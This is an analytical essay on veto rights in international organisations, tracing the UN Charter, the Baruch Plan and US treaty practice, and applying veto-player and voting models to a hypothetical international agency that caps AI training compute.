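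France's veto is the clearest example of one that the founders could have left out. Before the conference, the French government signalled that it would not take a permanent seat and hoped to lead the smaller states instead. Stettinius urged it to reconsider. French leaders realized that other countries would have a veto anyway, and a French diplomat pointed out that a veto of their own could keep the Council out of France's affairs, which then included a colonial empire. When France changed its mind, the veto's opponents lost their most powerful potential ally.

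The British had pressed for France's inclusion. James says they wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union and a second colonial power, while van der Merwe and Hadshar say they wanted to offset American influence within the Western camp. The United States pushed for China, which was then less powerful than the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Roosevelt considered Brazil for a sixth seat. These were choices about status and future alliances, and the organisation could have started without France, China or Brazil.

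It is harder to judge whether the veto had to be so broad. Some of it was negotiable, since Stalin gave up the demand that it cover discussion, and the Yalta formula had already removed part of it. Evatt's proposal would have removed more without exposing any great power to military action it opposed. But the Soviet Union had resisted a wider duty to abstain for months, and American politicians had begun to like the idea of an unrestricted veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that later habits mattered as much as the text, because both superpowers soon used the veto on matters far from war and peace. They add that the Cold War may have made this likely under any wording. The evidence supports the claim that founding the UN required giving three states a veto over the use of force, but not that it required giving five states vetoes as broad as those in the Charter.

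### An atomic authority without a veto on punishment

Less than a year after the Senate vote, the United States proposed to give up the veto on one subject, atomic weapons. The UN had set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve members in January 1946 to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The American plan began with a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still run safer facilities under licence.

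The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed no punishments. Its system was meant to give warning. By the report's estimate, a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and other states could use that time to respond, by war if necessary. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, thought a warning of three months to a year was too short. He wanted punishment to be certain, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups both opposed the addition as unworkable, but Truman approved it.

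Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. The authority would run its own daily business, and the Security Council would decide, without a veto, how to respond to grave violations. These included possessing a bomb illegally, separating material for one, seizing one of the authority's plants and obstructing its work. American officials argued that this left the Charter intact because states would accept the exception freely when they signed the atomic treaty, and because the exception applied only to these violations. They also noted that a state attacked with atomic weapons could defend itself under Article 51 without waiting for the Council.

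Wu calls this a significant departure from the American position of 1945 and attributes it partly to terror of the bomb. The United States had less to lose from the change than the Soviet Union did. Washington could expect most of the Council to vote with it, and it would keep its bombs until late in the process. A majority that the Soviet Union did not trust could have authorised military action against it. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation, thought any international control body would in reality probably be American.

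Gromyko replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council, where the veto applied, would oversee the arrangements. In July he said that weakening the unanimity of the permanent members might be fatal and that his government would accept no proposal that weakened it.

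The Soviet Union then softened its position on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through cables between Stalin and Molotov. In October, Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November, Molotov asked permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. By the end of the year, Gromyko was willing to let inspectors decide by majority "in appropriate cases". He thus accepted that the veto need not cover the inspectors' daily work, but he still insisted that it cover punishment for any violation they found.

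### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Van der Merwe and Hadshar state that the Baruch Plan failed that day because of a Soviet veto, but no country cast one. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote in the New York Herald Tribune as a triumph for Baruch, and a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening gives the same count. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, place the vote in the Security Council and describe the abstentions as an effective veto, but even in the Security Council an abstention would not have blocked a decision under the practice that had begun that April.

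The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and in March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the Commission. The Commission produced a second report that September, and in its third, in May 1948, it admitted deadlock. On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union formally vetoed an American resolution approving the majority's plan. Ukraine also voted against the resolution, and the other nine members voted for it.

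American officials had expected the veto. The U.S. State Department (1948) told its UN delegation that the Soviet Union was unlikely to vote in favour, and prepared a second resolution that would only pass the reports to the General Assembly. It wanted the debate to show the world that the majority's proposals were sound and that the Soviet Union had refused them. It also wanted the vote before July, because Ukraine and then the Soviet Union were about to chair the Council. Canada introduced the second resolution after the veto, and it passed, with the two opponents of the first abstaining. In November the Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but it could not make any state carry out the plan.

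The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, more than a year before the 1948 resolution. The Soviet Union did not need its veto to stop the plan from applying to it, because the control system required a treaty and Moscow could decline to sign. Even if the Council had approved the resolution, the authority would have had no right to enter a Soviet laboratory.

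### Why the plan failed

There is a reasonable case that the clause on punishment was to blame for the failure to reach agreement. Kihss described the veto as the only major point of divergence in December 1946. Baruch refused to compromise on it, and Wu, drawing on Bechhoefer's history of the negotiations, thinks he may have missed a chance for a deal. A Soviet amendment in 1947 repeated Gromyko's phrase about majority decisions "in appropriate cases". Asking which cases he meant would have shifted the talks from the veto to the powers of the control body, a less contentious subject. Bechhoefer also argued that Baruch let the Soviet Union oppose the plan for the wrong reason, since it could present itself as defending the Charter and avoid the details of inspection.

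But Kihss's account was too hopeful. According to the Australian cable, Gromyko also objected that day that the report did not place the control system firmly under the Security Council, and that a ban on atomic weapons ought to come first. Bechhoefer considered the timing of disarmament perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two sides. The United States promised to stop making bombs and give up its existing ones once safeguards worked, but it would not say when that would be. Truman had told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until other countries could not arm. The American army had shrunk quickly after the war while Soviet forces in Europe remained large, so the bomb had become a substitute for troops.

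A related difficulty was that the plan called for an early survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, after which the United States could have abandoned the process, still holding its bombs and knowing much more about its rival. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, before Washington decided whether to continue the game. More generally, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets for an attack on the Soviet Union, and they find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both governments.

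Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any agreement. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The recollection is late, but it is consistent with the Soviet programme, which continued throughout the talks and produced a test in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that American officials had also lost any faith they had in the plan by mid-1946 and kept negotiating largely for propaganda.

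They go further and call the veto strategically irrelevant. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann had made the same argument at the time, saying that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, by war if they chose, whatever the Council's rules said. This is persuasive as a point about military power, but it doesn't explain why both governments cared so much about the veto. A Soviet veto could not have stopped an American attack, but it would have denied the Americans a Council endorsement that could have made a war against the Soviet Union lawful and drawn other countries into it.

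On balance, the clause explains little of the failure. Without it, the two governments would still have disagreed about who disarmed first and what inspectors could see, and Stalin would still have been building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the outcome overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and the Soviet documents support them. The case is therefore weak evidence that a great power will reject a good agreement solely because it lacks a veto. Baruch's insistence did make an already unlikely agreement less likely, because negotiators spent months on how to punish violations of a treaty that neither side was ready to sign.

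## A model of the trade between participation and paralysis

A veto makes an international body safer for a state to join but makes it harder for the members to act. Simple models can show what each effect depends on. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the best-known model of paralysis to compare national governments, and it applies fairly well to an agency that sets limits on AI training.

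A veto player is an actor who must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, assumes that each veto player has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best, and prefers outcomes closer to that point. The winset is the set of outcomes that all the required actors prefer to the status quo. Nothing can change if the winset is empty, and only small changes are possible if it is small. The members may not think small changes are worth negotiating.

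### A training limit with two veto players

Suppose an agency limits the number of computing operations in a training run, and its members refer to the limit by its power of ten, so that 26 means 10²⁶ operations. The limit is now 27. The United States would prefer 26 and China would prefer 25. These positions are invented, but they lie between the 10²⁴ ceiling in the MIRI draft and the 10²⁷ threshold in MacAskill's plan.

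The present limit is one step from the United States' ideal point, so the United States prefers any limit between 25 and 27 to the present one. The present limit is two steps from China's ideal point, so China prefers any limit between 23 and 27. The winset is the range both prefer to the present limit, from 25 to 27.

The limit they settle on within that range depends partly on who makes the proposal. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer has a large advantage. As proposer, the United States would offer a limit of 26, and China would accept. If China were the proposer, it would offer a limit just above 25, which the United States would slightly prefer to 27. A veto lets a government refuse a bad offer but not choose the outcome, so the right to draft proposals is also worth bargaining over.

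Suppose they settle on 25.5. The United States would like a higher limit and China a lower one, so each vetoes what the other proposes. The same is true of any limit between 25 and 26. Whether this deadlock is a fault depends on the limit. Tsebelis takes no general position on stability, since people who like the status quo will want it to be hard to change. Scher and colleagues, for example, want this once a strict limit is in place.

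### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

The deadlock fixes only the number in the treaty, but governments care about the AI systems that number allows. The MIRI draft estimates that algorithmic progress brings a threefold gain each year, and at that rate a fixed limit loosens by about 0.48 steps a year. A limit of 25.5 would allow after one year roughly what 25.98 allowed at the start, and after two years roughly what 26.45 allowed.

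During the first year, the United States has no reason to agree to a lower number, because the limit is drifting towards the US ideal point. The limit is also moving away from what China wants, but China cannot stop it. Soon after the first year, the effective limit passes 26, and both governments want to tighten it. By the end of the second year, both would prefer any effective limit between about 25.55 and 26.45 to the current one, so a deal is possible again.

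The veto has therefore only delayed action, but the delay favours the more permissive government, which gets the limit it wanted by waiting. The length of the delay depends on the most permissive veto player. If a third member had a veto and an ideal point of 28, it would be more than five years before the members could agree to tighten the limit. If systems became dangerous at a level below that member's ideal point, the agreement would come too late.

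Tsebelis says "default solution" would be more accurate than "status quo", and the drafters of an AI treaty could choose a default that tightens over time. If the number in the treaty fell to a third of its value each year unless the members agreed otherwise, the effective limit would stay at 25.5, and the same two vetoes would keep it there.

### The number of veto players and the distance between them

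Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, because the existing players must still agree to any change. With the limit at 27, a third player whose ideal point is 26.5 would accept only limits between 26 and 27, which would halve the winset. A third player at 27.5 would want the limit raised, which would leave the winset empty.

But a third player at 25.5 would make no difference. Whenever the United States and China both prefer one limit to another, a player whose ideal point lies between theirs prefers it too. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Giving vetoes to France, Russia and the United Kingdom might therefore not make it any harder for an AI agency to change its limits if all three held intermediate positions, but drafters could not count on that. A government with a moderate view of training limits might have an extreme view of inspections, and its next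 leader might have different views on both while keeping the veto.

The distance between veto holders' preferences matters as well as their number, so two governments that are far apart can block more changes than five that largely agree. If the United States preferred a limit of 26.8 instead of 26, the gap between its ideal point and China's would grow from 1 step to 1.8. With the limit at 27, the winset would shrink from 2 steps to 0.4, because the United States would accept nothing below 26.6. The range of limits that neither government could change would also widen from 1 step to 1.8.

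Tsebelis offers the European Union as evidence that fewer vetoes make change easier. Its governments usually decided by unanimity until they signed the Single European Act, which introduced voting by qualified majority, a threshold above half but short of unanimity. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The voting rule was probably not the only cause, since the governments had already agreed that they wanted a single market.

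The model fits an AI agency badly in three respects. Tsebelis designed it for national politics, where the losing side can rarely leave. The example also treats each government as one person with one ideal point, yet an American president might accept a limit that the Senate would reject. If changing the limit required a treaty amendment, the Senate would be another veto player. Finally, the example covers only one subject, so it excludes bargains in which the United States accepts a lower limit and China accepts more inspections. Such bargains could break some of the deadlocks the example predicts.

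### Whether to join

Suppose a state considering membership expects the agency to make ten decisions. Eight would be worth +2 each to the state, and the other two would be worth −15 each, perhaps because they would force it to share technology or admit inspectors to military sites. Staying out is worth zero.

| Voting rule | Useful decisions adopted | Harmful decisions adopted | Value to the state |
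|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 8 | 2 | −14 |
| Only this state has a veto | 8 | 0 | +16 |
| This state and a rival can veto anything | 4 | 0 | +8 |
| Both can veto only the harmful class | 8 | 0 | +16 |

Under majority rule the state stays out, even though it likes four-fifths of the decisions the agency would make. With its own veto it blocks the two harmful decisions and joins. But a rival in the same position will want a veto too, and if it blocks half the useful decisions, membership is worth only +8. That is still better than staying out, so both states join, and the agency makes only half the useful decisions it could.

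The result depends on the state's outside option and on how much it loses when outvoted. If staying out were worth +10, the state would reject the half-paralysed agency even with a veto. Past a certain point, then, granting more vetoes can reduce participation. If each harmful decision lowered the state's payoff by less than 8, it would join under majority rule.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a general version of this trade. Members of a group face "external costs" when other members adopt something that harms them. As the number of people who must agree rises, these costs fall, reaching zero under unanimity, but bargaining takes more time and effort. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that a rational person would always choose unanimity if bargaining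 cost nothing. *The Costs of Decision-Making* adds that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only bargaining costs mattered. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

Forethought similarly concludes that states readily join international organisations with unanimity rules but struggle to do anything in them. It cites a survey in which people who worked at international organisations thought consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. The survey measured opinions rather than results, but the respondents see the bargaining at first hand.

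Buchanan and Tullock's curve has a serious gap when applied to AI, because external costs reach zero under unanimity only if the group's decisions are the sole source of harm. A state can also suffer from a dangerous training run that the agency failed to stop, and unanimity makes that failure more likely. The theory also covers only how many members must agree, not which ones. An AI agency that had the consent of a hundred governments but not of the United States or China would have done most of the bargaining for little of the benefit.

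### When a narrower veto does better

The last row of the table shows the benefit of limiting the veto to the kind of decision a state fears. Each rival can still protect itself, but neither can block the eight useful decisions, so the value of membership doubles from +8 to +16.

A narrow veto works only if the drafters can tell in advance which decisions will be harmful. If one of the two harmful decisions falls outside the protected class, the other members can adopt it, and the value to the state drops to +1. If both do, the value is back at −14. If each harmful decision has a probability *p* of falling outside the class, a narrow veto is worth 16 − 30*p* on average. This is better than mutual full vetoes when *p* is below about 27%, and better than staying out when *p* is below about 53%.

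Useful decisions can also fall inside the protected class by mistake, but these errors do much less harm. The state loses 2 each time the rival blocks one, so the narrow veto remains the better choice until the rival has blocked four. A government therefore has good reason to draw the class too widely, and to fight over who decides what belongs in it. AI makes the class harder to define, because a rule about reporting software updates may look technical when the treaty is signed but turn out to expose military secrets three years later.

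### Whether an outvoted state would obey

The table assumes that members carry out whatever the agency decides, but nobody can force a great power to comply. The economists Maggi and Morelli (2003) start from this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. They model a group whose joint action succeeds only if every member takes part. This reasonably describes a halt to dangerous training, since one leading developer that carried on could undo most of the benefit. In their model, a member that loses a vote can avoid the burden of complying, but the others then stop cooperating.

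Suppose a group of three meets these assumptions and, on each issue, every member is equally likely to support or oppose acting, independently of the others. Action is worth +1 to a supporter and −1 to an opponent. If everyone obeys, a member gains an average of one-quarter per decision under majority rule, twice the one-eighth it gains under unanimity. But an outvoted member can save 1 immediately by refusing. It will comply only if it values a benefit from the next decision at least 80% as much as the same benefit today. If the members are less patient than that, majority rule collapses and unanimity is the best they can do.

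Maggi and Morelli show that this pattern is general. The best rule is some form of majority if members' patience is above a critical level, and unanimity if it is below. Raising the required majority without reaching unanimity does not help, because a member that has lost the vote gains just as much by disobeying. Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments expect to agree more often or pay compensation to the losing side. It is also easier to sustain in organisations that make frequent decisions, because the next benefit comes sooner.

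At intermediate levels of patience, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority rule on the rest. This supports a narrow veto for a reason not shown in the table. An outvoted state would probably disobey on the most sensitive matters anyway, so the agency loses less by giving it a veto there. On this view, the United States and China should be especially hard to bind by majority vote if either believes that AI will soon give it a lasting lead, because that state would then place little value on future cooperation.

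The model explains unanimity better than it explains great-power vetoes. It assumes that the members are alike and choose the rule before they know which side of future issues they will be on, which is not true of the United States and China. Maggi and Morelli suggest that if some members had less to lose from a breakdown, the best rule might give vetoes to those members alone, since the others could not punish them effectively. This is the closest the model comes to justifying the permanent five's vetoes, but they offer it as an intuition without working it out. They also assume that everyone can see when a member disobeys, but detecting secret training runs is one of the main reasons for having an AI agency.

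### Acting outside the agency

A state with a good outside option can sometimes get past another state's veto. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower that bargains with other veto holders but can also act alone or with an ally. This option helps the superpower win agreements that the others would otherwise veto, although it usually has to settle for less than its ideal outcome.

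For example, suppose the training limit is 25.2, within the range where neither the United States nor China can change it. The United States could leave and let its companies train at 26.6. That is 0.6 steps from its ideal point of 26, while the present limit is 0.8 steps away, so it has an incentive to leave. For China, 26.6 would be much worse than a small increase. The threat of departure changes the default outcome from 25.2 to 26.6, and this changes the winset. Both countries would now prefer any limit between 25.4 and 26.6 to an American departure, so a deal at 25.5 becomes possible.

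If China thinks the United States is bluffing, it may veto the increase. The United States then leaves, and both countries do worse than they would have at 25.5. Voeten finds that uncertainty about whether the superpower would really act alone can lead to such outcomes, which every government wanted to avoid.

Voeten's model has one superpower, whereas an AI agency would have two members able to act alone. If China responded to an American departure by dropping its own limits, the race might take both countries to 28. That is two steps from the American ideal point, so the American threat to leave would no longer be credible. Outside options also favour the state that wants looser rules. In this example, the United States can raise its own limit by leaving, but China cannot tighten the limit on American companies by leaving unless it is willing to use pressure or force.

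### Voting no without using a veto

Part of the paralysis may come from making every objection a veto. Under unanimity, a government with mild doubts about a proposal must either block it or hide its doubts. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) studies an alternative called majority rule with veto power. Each member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it.

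Suppose five governments have separate evidence about whether a new training method is dangerous. Four have evidence that it is, and the fifth has weak evidence that it is safe. Under unanimity, the fifth government's "no" vote blocks a restriction it might have supported if it had known what the others knew. If the veto is separate from the "no" vote, the fifth government can vote no, lose four to one, and accept the result, saving its veto for proposals that would really harm it. The members can therefore pool what they know through the vote while each keeps its veto.

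Bouton and colleagues prove that this rule is at least as good for every member as the usual forms of unanimity, and better for some. In laboratory experiments, they also compared unanimity with and without "constructive abstention", a way to withhold support without blocking the decision, and the results strongly favoured allowing it (World Economic Forum, 2015). They recommend that NATO, the South American trade bloc Mercosur and the EU's Council consider a veto rule, and expect little resistance because no member would lose its protection (quoted in Mapping Ignorance, *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity*, 2018).

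The proof compares the rule with unanimity, so it does not show that a body with vetoes works better than one without them. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, an earlier version of the paper, the group wants to change the status quo only if the change leaves nobody worse off. An AI agency would sometimes need to act even when a country would be worse off, for instance by stopping a training run that was profitable for one country and dangerous for the rest. Governments would also have to refrain from vetoing every proposal they would otherwise have voted against. The rule would not help the two-member council in the MIRI draft, where an ordinary "no" from either government would already block the decision.

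## What the United States demands of international bodies

The president negotiates American treaties, but the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In a full chamber of 100, 34 senators can block a treaty even if the president and the other 66 support it. A veto in an AI agency's rules would therefore have to reassure that minority as well as the White House.

### Treaties, reservations and executive agreements

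The Senate can attach conditions to its consent to a treaty instead of rejecting it outright. A reservation changes the country's obligations, an understanding records how the United States reads a disputed passage, and other conditions bind the president at home. In August 1946 the Senate voted 60 to 2 to let the International Court of Justice hear cases against the United States, after Senator Tom Connally had persuaded his colleagues to exclude matters of domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". This exclusion gave the United States something close to a veto over cases against it, and no other country had to agree to it. But the court applies such exceptions in both directions, so a country that the United States sued could use the same one to avoid the case.

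A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires by making an executive agreement. Some of these agreements rest on an ordinary act of Congress, which needs a majority in each house, although Senate procedure often raises the threshold there to 60 votes. The United States joined the IMF and the World Trade Organization this way. Other executive agreements rest on the president's own powers and on existing laws. Many senators distrusted these, and in 1954 the Senate fell one vote short of approving a constitutional amendment to stop them from taking effect as domestic law without an act of Congress.

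If a president joins an agreement without Congress, the next president can leave it the same way. Barack Obama accepted the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without a Senate vote. Donald Trump left it in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Treaties are only somewhat safer, because presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that members of Congress brought after Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress can try to prevent such exits, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO on their own.

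An agreement that let foreign inspectors into private data centres would almost certainly need an act of Congress, because companies would otherwise have no duty to admit them. Congress could use the same act to approve membership of an AI agency and to restrict withdrawal from it. That would take fewer votes than a treaty and might last longer than an agreement the president signed alone.

### Blocking rights and membership

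The United States has joined international bodies that offered it a veto and bodies that did not, and it has stayed out of some of each kind, so a veto does not by itself decide whether it joins.

| Body | What the United States could block alone | Did it join? |
|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Most decisions of the Council and Assembly | No |
| UN Security Council | All decisions except procedural ones | Yes |
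| International Monetary Fund | Amendments and some other major decisions | Yes |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nothing | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Formal amendments | Yes |
| International Seabed Authority | Mining rules, revenue sharing and amendments on seabed mining | No |
| Test-ban treaty | Formal amendments | No |
| International Criminal Court | Nothing | No |

These eight cases rule out the simplest version of the claim that great powers need a veto, but they are too few, and too spread out over the decades, to establish how much a veto is worth. The reasons behind each decision are more informative than the count.

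The lack of an American veto mattered most at the International Criminal Court. At the 1998 Rome conference that founded the court, American negotiators opposed a prosecutor who could open a case without a referral from a government or the Security Council. They also wanted any case against an American soldier to require either American consent or a Council referral, which the United States could veto. The final text lets the prosecutor proceed unless the Council votes to suspend the case for a year. The United States cannot use its veto to stop a case, and any other permanent member can veto a suspension. The United States was one of seven countries to vote against the text. Bill Clinton signed it in 2000, but no president has sent it to the Senate.

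### Two inspection agencies

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the United Nations in 1953, and the Senate consented to its founding statute in June 1957 by 67 votes to 19. The agency's Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, makes most decisions by simple majority and sets the budget by a two-thirds majority. The Board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in atomic technology, so the United States has always had one, but its vote counts no more than any other member's.

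Two-thirds of the Agency's members can also amend the statute against American wishes. The Senate therefore consented on the condition that the United States would leave if an amendment took effect that the Senate had formally refused to accept. The Senate could not stop such an amendment, but the other members would have to consider whether it was worth losing the Agency's largest contributor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency asks little of the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the Agency's inspections, but exempts the recognised nuclear powers. The United States volunteered for inspections under an agreement that took effect in 1980 and kept the right to exclude any site of direct importance to national security. The Agency's own penalties are mild. Its Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of material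 and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent offender's privileges by a two-thirds majority. Only the Security Council can impose harsher penalties, and the United States has a veto there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required more of the United States, because it gives every member the same duties and opens American sites to inspection. Each of the 41 members of its Executive Council has one vote, and substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority. The Senate consented to ratification in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Any member, including the United States, can block a formal amendment by voting against it, but the United States has no veto over inspections, findings or penalties.

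The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main text, so the Senate attached 28 conditions, many of them instructions to the president. One bars sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories. In 1998 Congress also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right, and a refusal could put the United States in breach, but inspectors cannot force their way in. President Clinton also won over Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, by promising in writing to withdraw if other countries used the treaty's provisions on trade and assistance to spread chemical weapons.

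Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly made other countries give up theirs. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because members must restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Serious violations go to the Security Council, as they do under the IAEA statute.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are the best evidence that the United States will accept majority decisions about dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so in an AI agency. Under the IAEA, the United States kept its nuclear weapons, and under the OPCW it gave up chemical weapons it no longer wanted. An AI agency with a ceiling on training runs would instead restrict an industry in which the United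 States leads. The United States also kept other ways to protect itself, including a veto in the UN Security Council, which would decide the gravest cases.

### The seabed authority

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 comes closest to a direct test, because its other members changed the voting rules to meet American objections and the United States still did not join. The Convention covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters, and created the International Seabed Authority to manage mining of the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Ronald Reagan refused to sign it. Two of his main objections were that the United States would have too little influence over the Authority's decisions, and that amendments could bind it without the Senate's consent. He also opposed rules that would make mining companies transfer technology.

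In 1994 an additional agreement rewrote the mining provisions, removing the forced transfer of technology and the procedure that had allowed amendments to bind the United States without its consent. It also guaranteed the United States, without naming it, a place on the Authority's 36-member Council. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, and one of the four belongs to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect in November 1994, if that state wants it. The United States would keep that seat even if China's economy became larger.

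The Council tries to reach decisions by consensus. If it can't, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of those voting and fails if a majority in any one "chamber" opposes it. The four consumers form one chamber, four large investors in seabed mining form another, four mineral exporters form a third, and the developing countries among the remaining members form a fourth. Any three of the consumers can therefore defeat a proposal that all 33 other members support. The United States would need two partners to block a proposal this way, so it would not have a veto of its own.

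As a member of the International Seabed Authority's Council, the United States could block some decisions alone. A formal objection from any member stops the Council from adopting mining rules, proposing how to share the revenue, amending the seabed part of the Convention, or adopting measures to protect developing countries whose own mines lose business to seabed mining. Decisions that cost money also depend on the Finance Committee, which settles substantive matters by consensus. The five largest contributors to the budget, which would almost certainly include the United States, have seats on the committee until the Authority can cover its own expenses.

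Once the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. The United States and one other member of the four-member consumer chamber could save the plan by voting for it, because a tie in their chamber would prevent rejection.

President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the 1994 agreement to the Senate that October. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them by 19 to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. By July 2012, 34 senators had declared their opposition, just enough to defeat a treaty, even though the navy, the Chamber of Commerce and presidents of both parties had supported membership.

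Some opponents thought that supporters had exaggerated the American veto, and they were partly right about ordinary Council decisions. But no voting rule would have resolved several of their other objections. Under Article 82, a coastal state pays the Authority a share of the value of oil, gas and minerals extracted from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. The share rises to 7% after twelve years of production at a site. The United States could block a plan for distributing this money, but it would still have to pay. Critics also feared lawsuits under the Convention's compulsory system for settling disputes, where an American vote on the Council would not help.

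The United States could also do well outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It treats most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which it can invoke without joining, and a 1980 law lets it license American companies to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up those licences. The veto addressed Reagan's complaint about influence, but by the time it was offered, many senators saw little reason to join.

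### Objections to the nuclear test ban

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. The treaty fell far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Many opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions, and feared that the United States could not keep its warheads reliable indefinitely without testing them. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported many arms-control agreements, also complained that the treaty had no effective way of punishing violators.

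An American veto in the test-ban organisation would have answered none of these objections. With or without a veto, the ban would have applied from the first day, like the League's duty to defend other members' territory. A veto would not have helped detect a hidden Russian test or keep an ageing warhead working. If Russia and China had also received vetoes, the complaint about punishment would have been stronger. Critics already thought it would be too hard to get the 30 votes needed to inspect another country.

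Party politics contributed to the result. More than 60 senators had signed a letter asking their leaders to postpone the vote, and all but four Republicans then voted against the treaty. A calmer debate might have won more support, but probably not the 19 extra votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

The United States has a veto over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it. By not ratifying, the United States keeps the treaty from binding anyone. An AI treaty that required both American and Chinese ratification would give each country the same power before the agency's council first met.

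### Withdrawals since 2025

Trump's second administration has left international bodies mostly for reasons that have little to do with voting. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization, citing its handling of the Covid-19 pandemic, its susceptibility to political influence and the size of American payments. In July 2025 the administration announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. It objected to UNESCO's social programmes and its admission of Palestine as a member in 2011. A veto over new members would have let the United States block Palestine's admission, but it would not have addressed the objection to the programmes.

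In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations and treaties, 31 of them connected to the United Nations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them variously of waste, duplication, poor management, hostile agendas and threats to American sovereignty. The list included the UN climate convention, to which the Senate had consented in 1992. The convention's members decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters. American objections have therefore usually been enough to block or weaken a proposal. The administration gave up that influence because it opposed the convention's purpose.

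The administration's withdrawal list did not include the IAEA or the chemical weapons organisation, both of which could outvote the United States. The administration did leave a climate body where it could usually block decisions, which suggests that it cared more about what each body was for than about its power to block decisions there.

### A veto for the chairman

The same month, Trump founded the Board of Peace, whose voting rules suited him. The Security Council had authorised a board of that name in November 2025, with China and Russia abstaining, but only as a temporary administration for Gaza (Moitra, 2026, *The Charter of the Board of Peace*). The charter that the White House sent to prospective members, published by Magid in *Full text*, covers conflicts anywhere and does not mention Gaza.

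Each member state has one vote, and majority decisions are "subject to the approval of the Chairman". Fortune (2026) described the same rule from a draft that Bloomberg had seen. Trump is the first chairman. The chairman can also veto any decision of the smaller Executive Board at any time after it takes effect. The chairman must confirm every amendment and makes the final ruling in disputes about what the charter means. The organisation dissolves at the end of each odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it.

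Trump holds the veto personally. The charter separates the chairmanship from the American seat, and a US official told RNZ (2026) that Trump could remain chairman after leaving the White House, while a later president could appoint a new American representative. The United States might then have one ordinary vote in a body where a former president could block its proposals. Under the charter, the chairman names his own successor and can be replaced only if he resigns or if the Executive Board, whose members he selects, unanimously finds him incapacitated.

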